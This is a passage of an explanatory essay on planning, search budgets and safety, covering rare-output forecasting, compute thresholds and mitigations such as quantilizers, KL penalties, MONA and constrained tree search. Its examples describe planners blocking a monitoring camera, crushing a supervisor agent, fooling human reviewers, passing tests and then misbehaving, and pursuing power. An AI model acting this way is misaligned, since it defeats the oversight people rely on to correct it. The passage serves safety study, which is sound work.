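A larger budget also produces unlikely outputs more often. Suppose a model does something harmful in one response out of a million. A test of 1,000 responses has a 0.1% chance of catching it, but a service that gives ten million responses a day will produce about ten cases. If the service uses best-of-100 and the evaluator gives the harmful response the top score, the number rises to about 1,000 a day. An evaluator that rejects such responses would reduce the number almost to zero.

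A developer can't run a billion tests before every release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues, offers a way to extrapolate from a small test. For each query, the researchers estimate the *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that a single response to that query shows the behaviour. This probability is tiny for most queries. As the number of queries grows, the highest elicitation probability among them rises, and extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, describes how fast.

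Their method assumes that −ln(−ln p) rises linearly with ln n, where p is the elicitation probability of the riskiest of n queries. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces the behaviour once in 10<sup>8</sup> responses, and the riskiest of 10,000 produces it once in 10<sup>4</sup>. This hundredfold increase in queries halves the exponent from 8 to 4. Under the linear assumption, another hundredfold increase halves it again to 2, so the developer should expect a million queries to include one that produces the behaviour once in 100 responses. A user who sends that query a few hundred times will almost certainly see the behaviour.

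The researchers tested such forecasts on behaviours that included power-seeking actions and help with dangerous chemistry, and could predict risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had sampled. The method assumes that real queries resemble the test queries, which isn't true when people search for weaknesses. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting the ring attack, until Wang and colleagues trained a program to look for ways to beat it. A forecast based on ordinary games would probably have missed the attack.

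### Consequences for tests and rules

A test result is hard to interpret without knowing the search budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish a curve of performance against budget, report how many submissions the agent was allowed and how much feedback it received, and compare models at equal budgets. In their survey, Wei and colleagues also call for a standard way to report the computation a search uses.

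Both ends of the curve matter to a regulator. The high end indicates what a well-funded attacker could do now, and the low end what almost anyone could do. As tokens get cheaper, abilities that only a well-funded attacker could use become available to almost anyone, even if the model doesn't change. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for its tests by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. It also hopes to use runs with small budgets to predict the results of runs with large ones.

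Rules based on training compute have a more basic problem, which is that they don't count the compute used for search. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. A model below the threshold stays below it however much search its users run. If the trade-off between training and search found in Hex held, a model trained with a tenth of the threshold could match one at the threshold by searching 15 times as much. Nobody has shown that this trade-off holds for language models, but the AISI results leave little doubt that users can add substantial ability after training.

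The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a shift of spending from training to deployment could derail governance by training-compute thresholds. He thought the shift would also have some reassuring effects. If each task needs a great deal of computation, the first systems to match human workers may be too expensive to run in large numbers, and a thief who steals a model's weights still needs the hardware to use them well. He distinguished search at deployment from search that developers distil into the network, as with AlphaGo Zero, because distillation gives every later user the gains cheaply.

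Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had already defended thresholds in 2024 on narrower grounds, as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look. That defence holds up fairly well against Ord's argument. In AISI's tests, the newest models gained the most from large budgets, so training still largely determines who can get dangerous abilities by spending more. But a filter applied once, before release, can miss a smaller model that becomes dangerous when somebody gives it 50 million tokens per task. To catch it, a regulator would have to test some models below the threshold at budgets a serious attacker could afford, and repeat the tests as prices fall.

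## How a planner finds harmful plans without trying them

A larger search budget can let a planner look further ahead, and some harmful plans produce a reward only after many steps. A program that learns by trial and error has to carry out such a plan many times before it learns to repeat it reliably, so anyone watching has many chances to step in. But a planner can find the plan by searching within its environment model, then carry it out on the first attempt.

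### Blocking the camera

In September 2015, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described a toy world in which a robot can get around a safeguard. The robot moves on a five-by-seven grid and can push six blocks into a hole. The designers want exactly one block in the hole, so a camera covers the bottom row and ends the run when it detects a block going in. Each block that falls in gives the robot another chance of a reward, so it does best by pushing one block in front of the camera to obstruct its view and then pushing several others into the hole.

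In Gwern Branwen's *AI Risk Demos*, a deep Q-network controlling the robot learns to block the camera after perhaps 100,000 trials. A deep Q-network is a program that learns from experience how well each move tends to turn out. It has no model of the grid and doesn't plan. It repeats moves that have gone well and sometimes makes a random one, so it has to complete the whole trick by accident before it can start to prefer it.

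Branwen worries that people could wrongly conclude from this that somebody would always notice the bad behaviour in time. He proposes replacing the learner with MCTS, using the program that runs the grid as its environment model. The search could reach a position with the camera blocked, find the high rewards beyond it and pass their value back to the root. The robot would then make the first move of the trick without having tried it before. Branwen reports no results from this experiment.

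### How far ahead the trick pays

A planner would choose the trick when it scores higher than the honest plan. Suppose each block in the hole adds 10 points, each move subtracts 1 point, and pushing a block in takes five moves. Under the honest plan, the robot pushes in one block and scores 10 − 5 = 5. Blocking the camera takes six moves and uses up one block, but the robot can then push in the other five, for a score of 50 − 6 − 25 = 19.

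| Moves the planner looks ahead | Blocks in the hole | Score with the camera blocked | Score of the honest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| 16 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 21 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 31 | 5 | 19 | 5 |

With the same reward and the same model, a planner pushes in one block when it looks 20 moves ahead but blocks the camera when it looks 21 ahead.

Discounting has a similar effect. Suppose the planner looks all 31 moves ahead but multiplies whatever happens at move t by γ<sup>t−1</sup>, with γ below 1. The honest plan is then worth

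H = 10γ<sup>4</sup> − (1 + γ + γ<sup>2</sup> + γ<sup>3</sup> + γ<sup>4</sup>).

The trick costs six moves and then repeats the honest plan five times, so it is worth

D = γ<sup>6</sup>·H·(1 + γ<sup>5</sup> + γ<sup>10</sup> + γ<sup>15</sup> + γ<sup>20</sup>) − (1 + γ + … + γ<sup>5</sup>).

With γ = 0.9, the honest plan scores 2.5 and the trick scores −1.7. With γ = 0.99, the honest plan scores 4.7 and the trick scores 14.2. The trick starts to score higher at about γ = 0.953, an effective horizon of about 21 moves.

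The designers could subtract 15 points for blocking the camera. That brings the trick down from 19 to 4, just below the honest plan. But if somebody leaves a seventh block in the room, the trick scores 9 and the robot blocks the camera again. A fixed penalty works only if the designers know the most that the robot could gain by blocking the camera.

### A better model or more simulations

Branwen also discusses a related demonstration in which a second agent, A, stands in for a human supervisor. The robot can crush A in a corner and then push in as many blocks as it likes. Its behaviour depends on what its model includes:

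- If the model covers only the grid and the blocks, the robot sees A as something it could crush for no benefit. It pushes in one block.
- If the model also predicts that A will end the run after the first block, the best plan is to crush A and then push in every block.
- Suppose A also ends the run when nothing has happened for ten moves. If moves cost the robot nothing and its model leaves out this time limit, it may choose a way of crushing A that takes 11 moves, and fail every time. With the time limit in the model, it would look for a faster way.

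The robot with the poorest model of the world looks the safest, but it can become dangerous when an engineer improves the model for an unrelated reason. For example, a delivery robot needs a model of people to avoid running into them, and the same model could help it predict who will switch it off.

Branwen suggests that a search with 1,000 iterations might usually find a good plan while one with 10,000 usually finds the bad one. These figures are illustrative, but a rough calculation makes them plausible. Suppose a trained policy already handles the ordinary pushing, so the search only has to discover the six moves that block the camera. If it picks each move at random from four directions and only one sequence works, each simulation has a 1 in 4,096 chance (1/4<sup>6</sup>) of finding it. A search with 1,000 simulations finds the sequence 22% of the time, and one with 10,000 finds it 91%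 of the time. A real MCTS program does not search at random and could take longer, because the first moves of the trick lose points and earn nothing.

The change in this calculation is gradual, so testing can catch it early. If finding the trick once is enough for the search to choose it, a tester who runs the smaller search 20 times has a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. Testing gives no early warning when lookahead increases from 20 to 21 moves, because a planner limited to 20 moves always chooses the honest plan.

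### Most plans for a very hard goal

The robot blocks the camera because the camera keeps it from getting a higher score. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argues that planners pursuing almost any sufficiently hard goal will encounter similar obstacles, including people.

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (MIRI, 2023), Bensinger imagines a collection of every plan that anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely to be drawn. We keep only the plans that would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as a fast computer emulation of a human brain, and pick one at random. Bensinger thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. A plan that succeeds at such a task usually has to develop knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things, and it is more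 likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats. People use up resources, and they might interfere by building a rival AI.

In Bensinger's view, the danger comes from the difficulty of the task, so it doesn't depend on who carries out the plan. Bensinger claims this of the vast majority of successful plans and accepts that there are exceptions.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, by the LessWrong writer Raemon, applies the idea to curing cancer in a fictionalised conversation with John Wentworth. A researcher might ask an AI for 100 plans and expect about half to be reasonable. Wentworth's character answers that most plans don't work, and that most of the plans that work involve gaining power. Most ways of gaining power are bad for people, because human values take far more information to specify than power-seeking does.

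Suppose an acceptable plan has to respect 20 things that people care about, and a random working plan respects each of them half the time. Then only about one working plan in a million is acceptable, and a list of 100 working plans has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing one. But if the generator's working plans respect each one 95% of the time, 36% of them are acceptable. So the argument depends heavily on how the plans are generated.

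### Do AI systems draw plans at random?

Bensinger's next premise is that current machine learning will produce systems whose plans are, in the ways that matter, closer to random draws than to the plans of brilliant people. Training on human text doesn't reassure him, because a network can learn to predict people without becoming like them.

However, a language model asked to cure a disease mostly proposes things like laboratory experiments and clinical trials, because people write about those. It doesn't choose from every plan that anyone could write. If its plans closely match human plans, they are about as safe, whatever computation produced them. But the match holds for the kinds of problems in the training data, and a cure that no one has found may require something quite different. Bensinger makes this point about all novel scientific work.

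Selecting for success can also remove much of the protection that human training data provides. In the table, harmful plans succeed 90% of the time. A human-like generator proposes a harmful plan once in 1,000 attempts, while a near-random generator does so half the time.

| How often harmless plans succeed | Harmful share of successful plans, human-like generator | Harmful share of successful plans, near-random generator |
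|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 90% |
| 1% | 8% | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 47% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 99.99% |

The human-like generator is far safer when harmless plans succeed reasonably often. On the hardest goal, the two generators are much closer in safety because very few harmless plans pass the selection. These figures are invented. A weak system's plans for gaining power would mostly fail, and if they succeeded no more often than harmless plans, selection wouldn't favour them. So the argument applies only to a planner that is good enough to make harmful plans work.

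A generator can also stop resembling people if developers train it on its own successes, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. Unless someone filters out the harmful plans, the proportions in the table then become its starting point.

### Why chess programs stay on the board

In a comment on Raemon's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo tested the argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks. They ranged from beating a grandmaster at chess to taking over the galaxy, and included writing a Shakespeare-level poem, solving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a billion-dollar company. The argument clearly fails for chess, since chess programs beat grandmasters without seizing any resources. Ngo was willing to accept that it works for taking over the galaxy. He asked why curing cancer should count as one of the dangerous tasks, when the argument has the same structure for every task.

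Several commenters said that chess programs are safe because their plans can contain only chess moves. A planner that knew about the outside world would have other ways to win. One commenter imagined it advising the player to ask the grandmaster about a trip to Madrid, to hint that the player knows about an affair. Another said that a person given the same task would get a copy of Stockfish instead of learning chess.

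Ngo agreed that a very capable agent would do such things, but thought this was little evidence about the first system able to do a given task, because a very capable agent is dangerous whatever its task. He saw reasons to doubt that the first AI that can do groundbreaking science will also be good at taking over the world. Evolution shaped humans strongly for pursuing goals in the world and hardly at all for abstract thought, so a machine might be better than people at science but much worse at gaining power.

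A task can be very hard for people and still be safe to give to a powerful search, as chess is. The environment model limits which plans the search can find, as it did for the robot whose model left out A's power to end the run. It is unclear whether a model of cells and molecules would be enough to cure cancer. One commenter thought a specialised system of that kind might work, provided it couldn't infer that a larger world exists. Founding a company is a harder case. Another commenter argued that a company with a real product in a competitive industry has to outwit its rivals, and that outwitting people in general is a small step further.

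### Systems that only state plans

If the harm comes from carrying out a plan, developers could build a system that only writes plans and lets people decide whether to follow them. Ngo proposed this in a 2021 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Yudkowsky accepted that a planner that considered only hypothetical situations might be somewhat safer, but he pointed out that anyone could make it dangerous by giving it the real world as its hypothetical situation.

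Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, continued the argument with Yudkowsky in a written discussion in November 2021. He thought that having an AI state plans without executing them raises the level of intelligence at which the problem becomes deadly, but doesn't solve it. A deadly plan would have to be complicated enough that the people following it didn't realise where it led. He saw a real chance that measures like this would be enough until AI could help make the world safe from later, more dangerous systems.

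Yudkowsky argued that sufficiently powerful plans would be too complicated to check. His usual example is a plan for building nanotechnology, which could include megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms. No person could work out what every instruction was for. A plan simple enough to check might be harmless, but it probably wouldn't achieve much.

Another difficulty, raised in a comment under Raemon's post, is that a complete plan may be too large to write down. If a research project has ten experiments with ten possible results each, and every result calls for a different next step, the full plan has ten billion branches. A planner can shorten it by writing "run this program and do what it recommends", or by giving one step at a time and asking for the result. As with the replanning delivery robot, people then approve only the start of what will happen. The commenter allowed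 that a cure for cancer might not need this, since a lot of fast trial and error could be enough.

Other commenters discussed whether good advice could replace the branches. They asked if a perfect chess book would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. One was sure Carlsen would still win, because he calculates faster and has practised more. Another thought a superhuman author might find a hundred new concepts that make strong play much easier to learn. If short advice can teach that much skill, people could learn from a planner without running a program they don't understand.

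### Two claims about dangerous plans

Part of the disagreement came from a misunderstanding. Shah first took Yudkowsky's claim that the plan itself is dangerous to mean that any plan capable of building nanotechnology is dangerous, whoever wrote it. Shah thought this was obviously false, since a well-meaning author could write a safe one. He asked whether Yudkowsky, with enough extra intelligence, would be unable to write a plan that helped an alien civilisation and left the aliens able to correct him. Yudkowsky answered that he could write such a plan but wouldn't want to if he disliked the aliens' goals.

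Shah then realized Yudkowsky was instead arguing that reading the plans of a superintelligence with bad goals makes people no safer, because it would choose a plan that convinces them and still serves those goals. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, said that limiting a system to producing plans helps "very little (not nothing, but very little)". He agreed that a powerful system that only produced plans that leave people in control would mostly solve the problem, but he thought the hard part was getting a system to aim for such plans.

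This is compatible with Bensinger's argument, which is only that safe plans are rare among successful ones. Their rarity is no reason to reject a safe plan once somebody has found it.

Whether it helps to have a reviewer read the plan depends on how the planner chooses which plan to show. Of 1,000 successful plans from the human-like generator in the third row of the table, 474 are harmful. If the reviewer approves every harmless plan and catches 95% of the harmful ones, about 24 harmful plans get past. If the planner shows a plan at random, the review is very useful, because only 4% of approved plans are harmful, compared with 47% of all the successful plans.

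Now suppose that harmful plans get higher scores, as blocking the camera did. A planner that ignores the reviewer shows a harmful plan first, and the reviewer catches it 95% of the time. If the operators asked for another plan after each rejection, they would approve a harmful one after about 20 requests on average. But they would probably notice long before then that something was wrong with the planner, which supports Shah's view. A planner that predicts the reviewer's decisions would show one of the 24 harmful plans that the reviewer would approve. This is the situation Yudkowsky had in mind, a case of fooling the evaluator in which the evaluator is a person.

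The planner can do this only if its model includes the reviewer. Shah asked for a concrete account of how things go wrong, and Yudkowsky suggested imagining a much larger version of something like MuZero, trained on video games, text, images and robot tasks. To play Super Mario Bros., such a system has to predict what the game's enemies will do. In his story, it later learns to predict people in the same way, because they affect some of its tasks, and it starts to plan around them without any engineer deliberately adding people to its model. Shah expected this to happen eventually, though perhaps not as quickly as Yudkowsky expected.

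Having a planner only output plans gives some protection as long as the plans are short enough to understand and the planner isn't choosing them for their effect on the reader. The second condition no longer holds if developers train the planner on people's approval of its plans, because that rewards it for predicting what people will approve.

### Long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) turned concerns like these into a policy proposal. It focuses on *long-term planning agents*, which prefer plans they expect to serve a given goal better over a long period. If people give a highly capable agent of this kind the goal of maximizing its reward, and might later withhold that reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove them from the process. The camera-blocking robot has the same incentive on a small scale.

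The article proposes that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. It does not rely on safety tests, because an agent that can tell it is being tested can behave well until the test is over. A test that gave the agent a real opportunity to escape human control would itself be dangerous.

A planner can pass a test and then misbehave even if it has no concept of a test. In a room with three blocks, blocking the camera uses one block and leaves two to push in, for a score of 4. The honest plan scores 5, so the robot behaves well however often the designers test it there. In a room with four blocks, blocking the camera scores 9, so the robot does it on its first run.

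The same example also suggests an answer to the article's pessimism about testing. Designers who tested the robot in simulated rooms of different sizes would discover the problem without risk. Shah had taken a similar position in 2021, when he mostly rejected the idea that people can learn almost nothing about systems they can't control from work on systems they can. He listed three reasons someone might believe it. Weaker systems might lack the general ability that causes the trouble, or they might be misaligned and behave well only until they have a chance to act. Progress might also be so fast that nobody has time to study the last safe systems. The robot fits none of these, because its designers can copy its whole world and change one number at a time. A developer can't copy a company or a government this way, so tests of an agent that works in one will miss some of the opportunities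 it later has.

The proposal also depends on what counts as long-term. For the robot, the dangerous horizon begins at 21 moves, but if blocking the camera took one move instead of six, it would begin at 11. Even so, an inspector can read an explicit search's depth limit and discount factor in its code. A network trained to copy the results of long searches has no such settings, so a regulator would have to ask how far ahead those searches went.

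## Ways to limit how hard a system searches

A short planning horizon keeps the robot from blocking the camera, but it also keeps a planner from finding good long-term plans. Designers can instead change how the planner selects a plan, which candidates it treats as reliable, or which actions it may take to reach its goal.

### Choosing at random from the best plans

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the *quantilizer*, which ranks plans by score and picks one at random from the best fraction q. With q = 1 it copies the generator, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches ordinary maximization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests using a base distribution of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. A quantilizer that has to make money on the stock market would then mostly trade like one of the better human traders, while a maximizer might cause a crash.

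A program can approximate this by drawing 10,000 plans, ranking them and picking one at random from the top 100, which gives q = 0.01.

The guarantee follows from a short calculation. Let D(a) be the probability that the generator produces plan a, and let h(a) be the harm the plan does, which is never negative. The best fraction q of plans has a total probability of q. Choosing only from that fraction multiplies the probability of each plan in it by 1/q and reduces all the others to zero. The quantilizer's probability Q(a) is therefore at most D(a)/q, and its expected harm is

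Σ Q(a)·h(a) ≤ (1/q)·Σ D(a)·h(a).

The sum on the right is the generator's expected harm. The formula doesn't include the evaluator's scores, so the limit holds even if the evaluator scores the most harmful plans highest.

Suppose one human trading plan in 100,000 does $10 million of damage to other people, and the rest do none. The generator's expected harm is $100 per decision. The expected harm of a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is at most 100 times that, or $10,000 per decision. It reaches that limit if every harmful plan is in the top 1%, in which case it picks one about once in 1,000 decisions. A maximizer that considered every plan would pick a harmful one every time if it ranked highest.

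Best-of-N has a similar limit. If the generator produces a plan from some class with probability p, the chance that at least one of N draws belongs to that class is at most Np. Best-of-N can only select a plan that was drawn, so the chance that it selects one from the class is also at most Np. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit, 100p, as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

With best-of-N, more computation always means stronger selection, but a quantilizer can draw a million plans, choose from the top 10,000 and keep the same limit. In the earlier example, one plan in 1,000 fooled the evaluator, and best-of-10,000 almost always chose one of these plans. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses such a plan 10% of the time. Its choice is worth about 1.7 on average, slightly more than best-of-N achieves with any number of candidates.

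### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee depends on how rarely the generator produces disastrous plans. If one in 100 of its plans is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might choose a disastrous plan every time and still satisfy the guarantee.

It also assumes that the score leaves out harms but no benefits. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, extends it to cases with hidden benefits. Suppose the generator's plans lose k on average through effects that the score omits, and no plan gains more than c through such effects. The quantilizer's expected hidden loss is then at most

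k/q + c·(1 − q)/q.

With k = 1 and q = 0.01, the limit is 100 if there are no hidden benefits, but 595 if a plan can have a hidden benefit of up to 5. The limit rises because benefits in ordinary plans can offset serious harms in a few others, so the generator's average understates how harmful its worst plans are. If hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large, there is no guarantee unless the system just copies the generator.

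*When to use quantilization* considers that last case realistic for a fully autonomous system, since its actions can have large and complicated effects in either direction. For narrower tasks, it says a quantilizer could be worth using, but only if a result moderately better than a person's is enough and the designers have put everything important into either the score or the demonstrations. The essay leaves open whether any important task meets these conditions.

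Experiments give quantilizers mixed support. Carey trained networks to imitate the highest-scoring human attempts at three simulated tasks, each with a misleading score. In one, the score rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, and a system that maximized it learned to fall over instead of hopping. Quantilizers did better than maximizers on all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse on the other two. Small datasets may be part of the reason, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is only about four games.

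A quantilizer can also miss the plans that make search valuable. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37, which professional commentators first took for a mistake but which helped it win. AlphaGo's policy network put the chance of a human choosing that move at about 1 in 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 and human play as its base distribution would choose it at most 1% of the time. Lowering q to 0.0001 would let the quantilizer play the move whenever it had the top score, but would also raise the limit on harm to 10,000 times the human level. No q helps when the good plan is as rare as the bad one and the evaluator can't distinguish them.

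Another worry is that an agent that settles for a good result might get one by building a maximizer. According to MIRI's summary, a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under its base distribution. This argument is weaker for office work or programming, because people in those jobs run optimization software every day.

### Many decisions in a row

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any one choice becomes, but this limit can loosen very quickly over several choices. Suppose a harmful plan needs three unusual steps, and a person takes each of them 1% of the time. If the choices are independent, the person completes the plan once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses each step separately may take all three every time, if they have the highest scores. Over T decisions, a sequence can become up to (1/q)<sup>T</sup> times as likely as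 it was for the person.

If the total factor is to stay at 100 over ten decisions, each decision can contribute a factor of only about 1.6. That requires q = 0.63, so the system would choose at random from the best 63% of actions, which is hardly selecting. It could instead choose one complete plan at the start and carry it out, but then it couldn't respond to a locked gate.

The problem is less severe when each decision carries a separate risk. Ten independent trades with the same limit have at most ten times the expected harm of one. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions with finitely many states and actions, assuming that the harms from different decisions are independent. Its algorithm computes the best quantilizing policy in polynomial time, so finding it is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. The independence assumption is doubtful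 for a plan like blocking the camera, where the early moves do harm only because of what they make possible later.

### Staying close to a learned imitation

Developers of language models more often penalize a system for diverging from a base model than have it choose at random. If the base model almost never does something terrible, a system that does it often incurs a large penalty. It seems, then, that the system won't do anything a trusted person wouldn't do.

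Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the penalty for diverging from the base model becomes unreliable for advanced agents because the base model is only a learned imitation of the trusted people. Suppose an operator never switches off a safety log. A limited record of the operator's behavior can't establish this, so an imitation trained on it might give the action a 1% chance. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitation, switching off the log 1% of the time, then incurs no penalty, even though its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the operator is infinite.

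New situations make this worse. Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the behaviour it has seen and gives more weight to shorter ones. Each explanation of the form "the person behaves like this" has a counterpart of the form "the person behaves like this until event E, and then does whatever earns the most reward". Both predict the same behaviour until E happens, so data from before E cannot distinguish them. If the second needs 100 more bits to write down, its weight is at least 2<sup>−100</sup> times that of the first.

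That weight is tiny, but an agent that switches to the second kind of behaviour is penalised for it only once, by at most about 100 bits (69 nats), however long it continues. Suppose its developers allow an average divergence of 0.01 nats per token over 10,000 tokens. The total allowance is then 100 nats, which is enough for the switch. The penalty for switching to reward-seeking can be this small because a short program can produce that behaviour.

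More training data helps very little, because the theorem requires only an event that has never happened before and is simple to describe, and such events run out extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which still encounter road conditions missing from their enormous datasets.

No real language model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so the theorem doesn't show that present training methods fail in this way. Cohen and colleagues also trained Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, with such a penalty. The base model tended not to rule out simple behaviour, and the trained agent exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. The experiment supports part of the argument but doesn't show that near-perfect reward-seeking is simple enough for a real model to treat as plausible.

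A quantilizer whose base distribution is a learned imitation has the same weakness. If the imitation gives a 1 in 10,000 chance to something the person would never do, q = 0.01 can raise it to 1%. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. They prove that an ideal version would avoid the problem, but it takes too much computation to run, and nobody yet has an approximation good enough to test.

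### Large budgets with less trust in unusual candidates

A designer may want to generate many candidates without always choosing the one with the highest score. Khalaf and colleagues tested *soft best-of-N*, which draws N candidates and picks one with probability proportional to e<sup>λ·score</sup>. Suppose 100 candidates include ten good plans that score 2, one worthless plan that fools the evaluator and scores 3, and 89 ordinary plans that score 0. Choosing the highest score would always select the worthless plan, while soft best-of-N with λ = 1 would select it about 11% of the time, a good plan about 40% of the time, and an ordinary plan about 49% of the time.

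| λ | Picks a good plan | Picks the plan that fools the evaluator | Picks an ordinary plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 89% |
| 1 | 40% | 11% | 49% |
| 2 | 53% | 39% | 9% |
| Very large (best-of-N) | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With a moderate λ, the rule makes good use of the ten good plans, although it can't identify which high score is wrong. The rule has two settings, N and λ. Khalaf and colleagues offer a variant with only one, in which the program draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and runs ordinary best-of-N with that many candidates.

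Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use a penalty called χ² (chi-squared), which grows much faster than the Kullback–Leibler divergence when a rare response becomes common. The best distribution under this penalty multiplies each response's original probability by

(score − t)/β,

or by zero if the score is below t. Here β is the weight of the penalty, and t is whatever value makes the probabilities sum to 1. Exponential weights, by contrast, give way to a large enough score.

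In the earlier example, the one-in-a-million plan that the evaluator overrated rose to a probability of about 2% when it scored 10 and 99.8% when it scored 20. Under the χ² rule, with β = 1 and ordinary plans scoring 0, the same scores raise it to only 11 and 21 in a million. The multiplier grows linearly with the score, so even a greatly inflated score has a limited effect.

Huang and colleagues' method, *inference-time pessimism*, draws N responses and accepts one at random, with probabilities based on their scores, so that the result approximates this distribution. They prove that beyond a certain point, which depends on β, drawing more responses doesn't make the result worse. On GSM8K with a weak reward model, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while that of inference-time pessimism levelled off.

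They also prove that no method can fully make up for a poor evaluator. Suppose an ideal selector would choose among the best 1% of the generator's responses, and the reward model's typical error is 0.02 on the responses the generator usually produces. Any method that sees only the responses, their probabilities and their scores will fall at least 0.05 short of the ideal selector in some cases. This shortfall grows with the error and with the square root of how rare the good responses are, so any such method still needs a generator that produces good responses reasonably often.

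The χ² rule treats all rare responses alike, including good ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, call it too conservative, and say that for most of the models tested, it struggled to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Their own method, *caution*, gives each response its own penalty:

1. They take one internal layer of the reward model as a summary of each response.
2. They train a smaller network to predict that summary, using ordinary responses from the generator.
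3. For each new candidate, they measure the smaller network's prediction error. A large error suggests that the candidate is unlike the responses in its training data.
4. They subtract a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and choose the candidate with the highest result.

Their main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to generate up to 512 candidates per problem. They trained the smaller network only on GSM8K, so the two harder benchmarks test it on problems from outside its training data.

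| Selector | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Caution (both) | 82.6% | 81.1% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the reward model lost nearly eight points between its best N and 512 candidates, while caution lost 1.5. The 1.5-point decline, which appears in Yu and colleagues' own table, contradicts their statement that caution improves steadily with N. The 15.5% improvement they report compares caution's peak with the reward model's result at N = 512. When both use 512 candidates, the gain is 9.6 percentage points.

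On the two harder benchmarks, selection worked best without the reward model, by choosing the most familiar-looking response. So the penalty helped most where the reward model was worst, and it would help less with a good evaluator. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the penalty probably caught this answer because it lacked the required format for the final result. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognizing format rather than sound reasoning.

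Favoring familiar plans does little for safety if training has already made a bad plan familiar. It also makes a system less likely to discover good unfamiliar plans, such as AlphaGo's move 37, which looked strange to experts.

### Approving one step at a time

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind limit which results can reinforce an action. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action for rewards that follow it, even many steps later. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward and a supervisor's judgment of how useful the action will be in the future.

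One test of MONA used a small grid with boxes, a hole and a camera, much like Armstrong's. An agent trained in the ordinary way learned to block the camera, while a MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. The supervisor doesn't have to recognize the trick. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each move, and the supervisor adds 3 points for a move that seems to bring a box closer to the hole. A move towards the hole is then worth 2 points, and a move towards the camera is worth −1. The agent has no reason to start the trick, because the rewards for finishing it don't count.

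MONA relies on the supervisor judging each action before seeing its long-term result. If people wait for the outcome and approve whatever worked, they bring back the incentive that MONA removes. MONA also does nothing about harm within a single step. Designers have to keep steps small because an action such as "run this program" could contain an entire plan.

Under MONA, the supervisor's foresight also limits what the agent can learn. A supervisor who shared the commentators' first reaction to move 37 would have trained the agent not to play it. Supervisors could consult a long search before rating each move, but the agent would then learn that search's strategy, including any trick the supervisors failed to notice.

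### Costs and guardrails inside the planner

Constrained tree search tracks harm separately from reward. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduces a version that keeps two averages for each branch, one for reward and one for harm, which it calls cost. The program selects the branch with the highest value of average reward minus λ times average cost, plus an exploration bonus. It raises λ when the current plan's predicted cost is above a set limit and lowers λ when it is below.

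Suppose one route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, another has a reward of 6 and a cost of 1, and the limit on average cost is 2. The two routes tie at λ = 4/3. The best policy within the limit takes the first route a third of the time, for an average cost of exactly 2 and an average reward of about 7.3. Averaging works for a cost like fuel. If the cost is the risk of injuring somebody, designers probably don't want a robot that takes the dangerous route on a third of its trips, even if its average risk is within the limit. They could instead have the program discard every branch whose predicted cost is above the limit.

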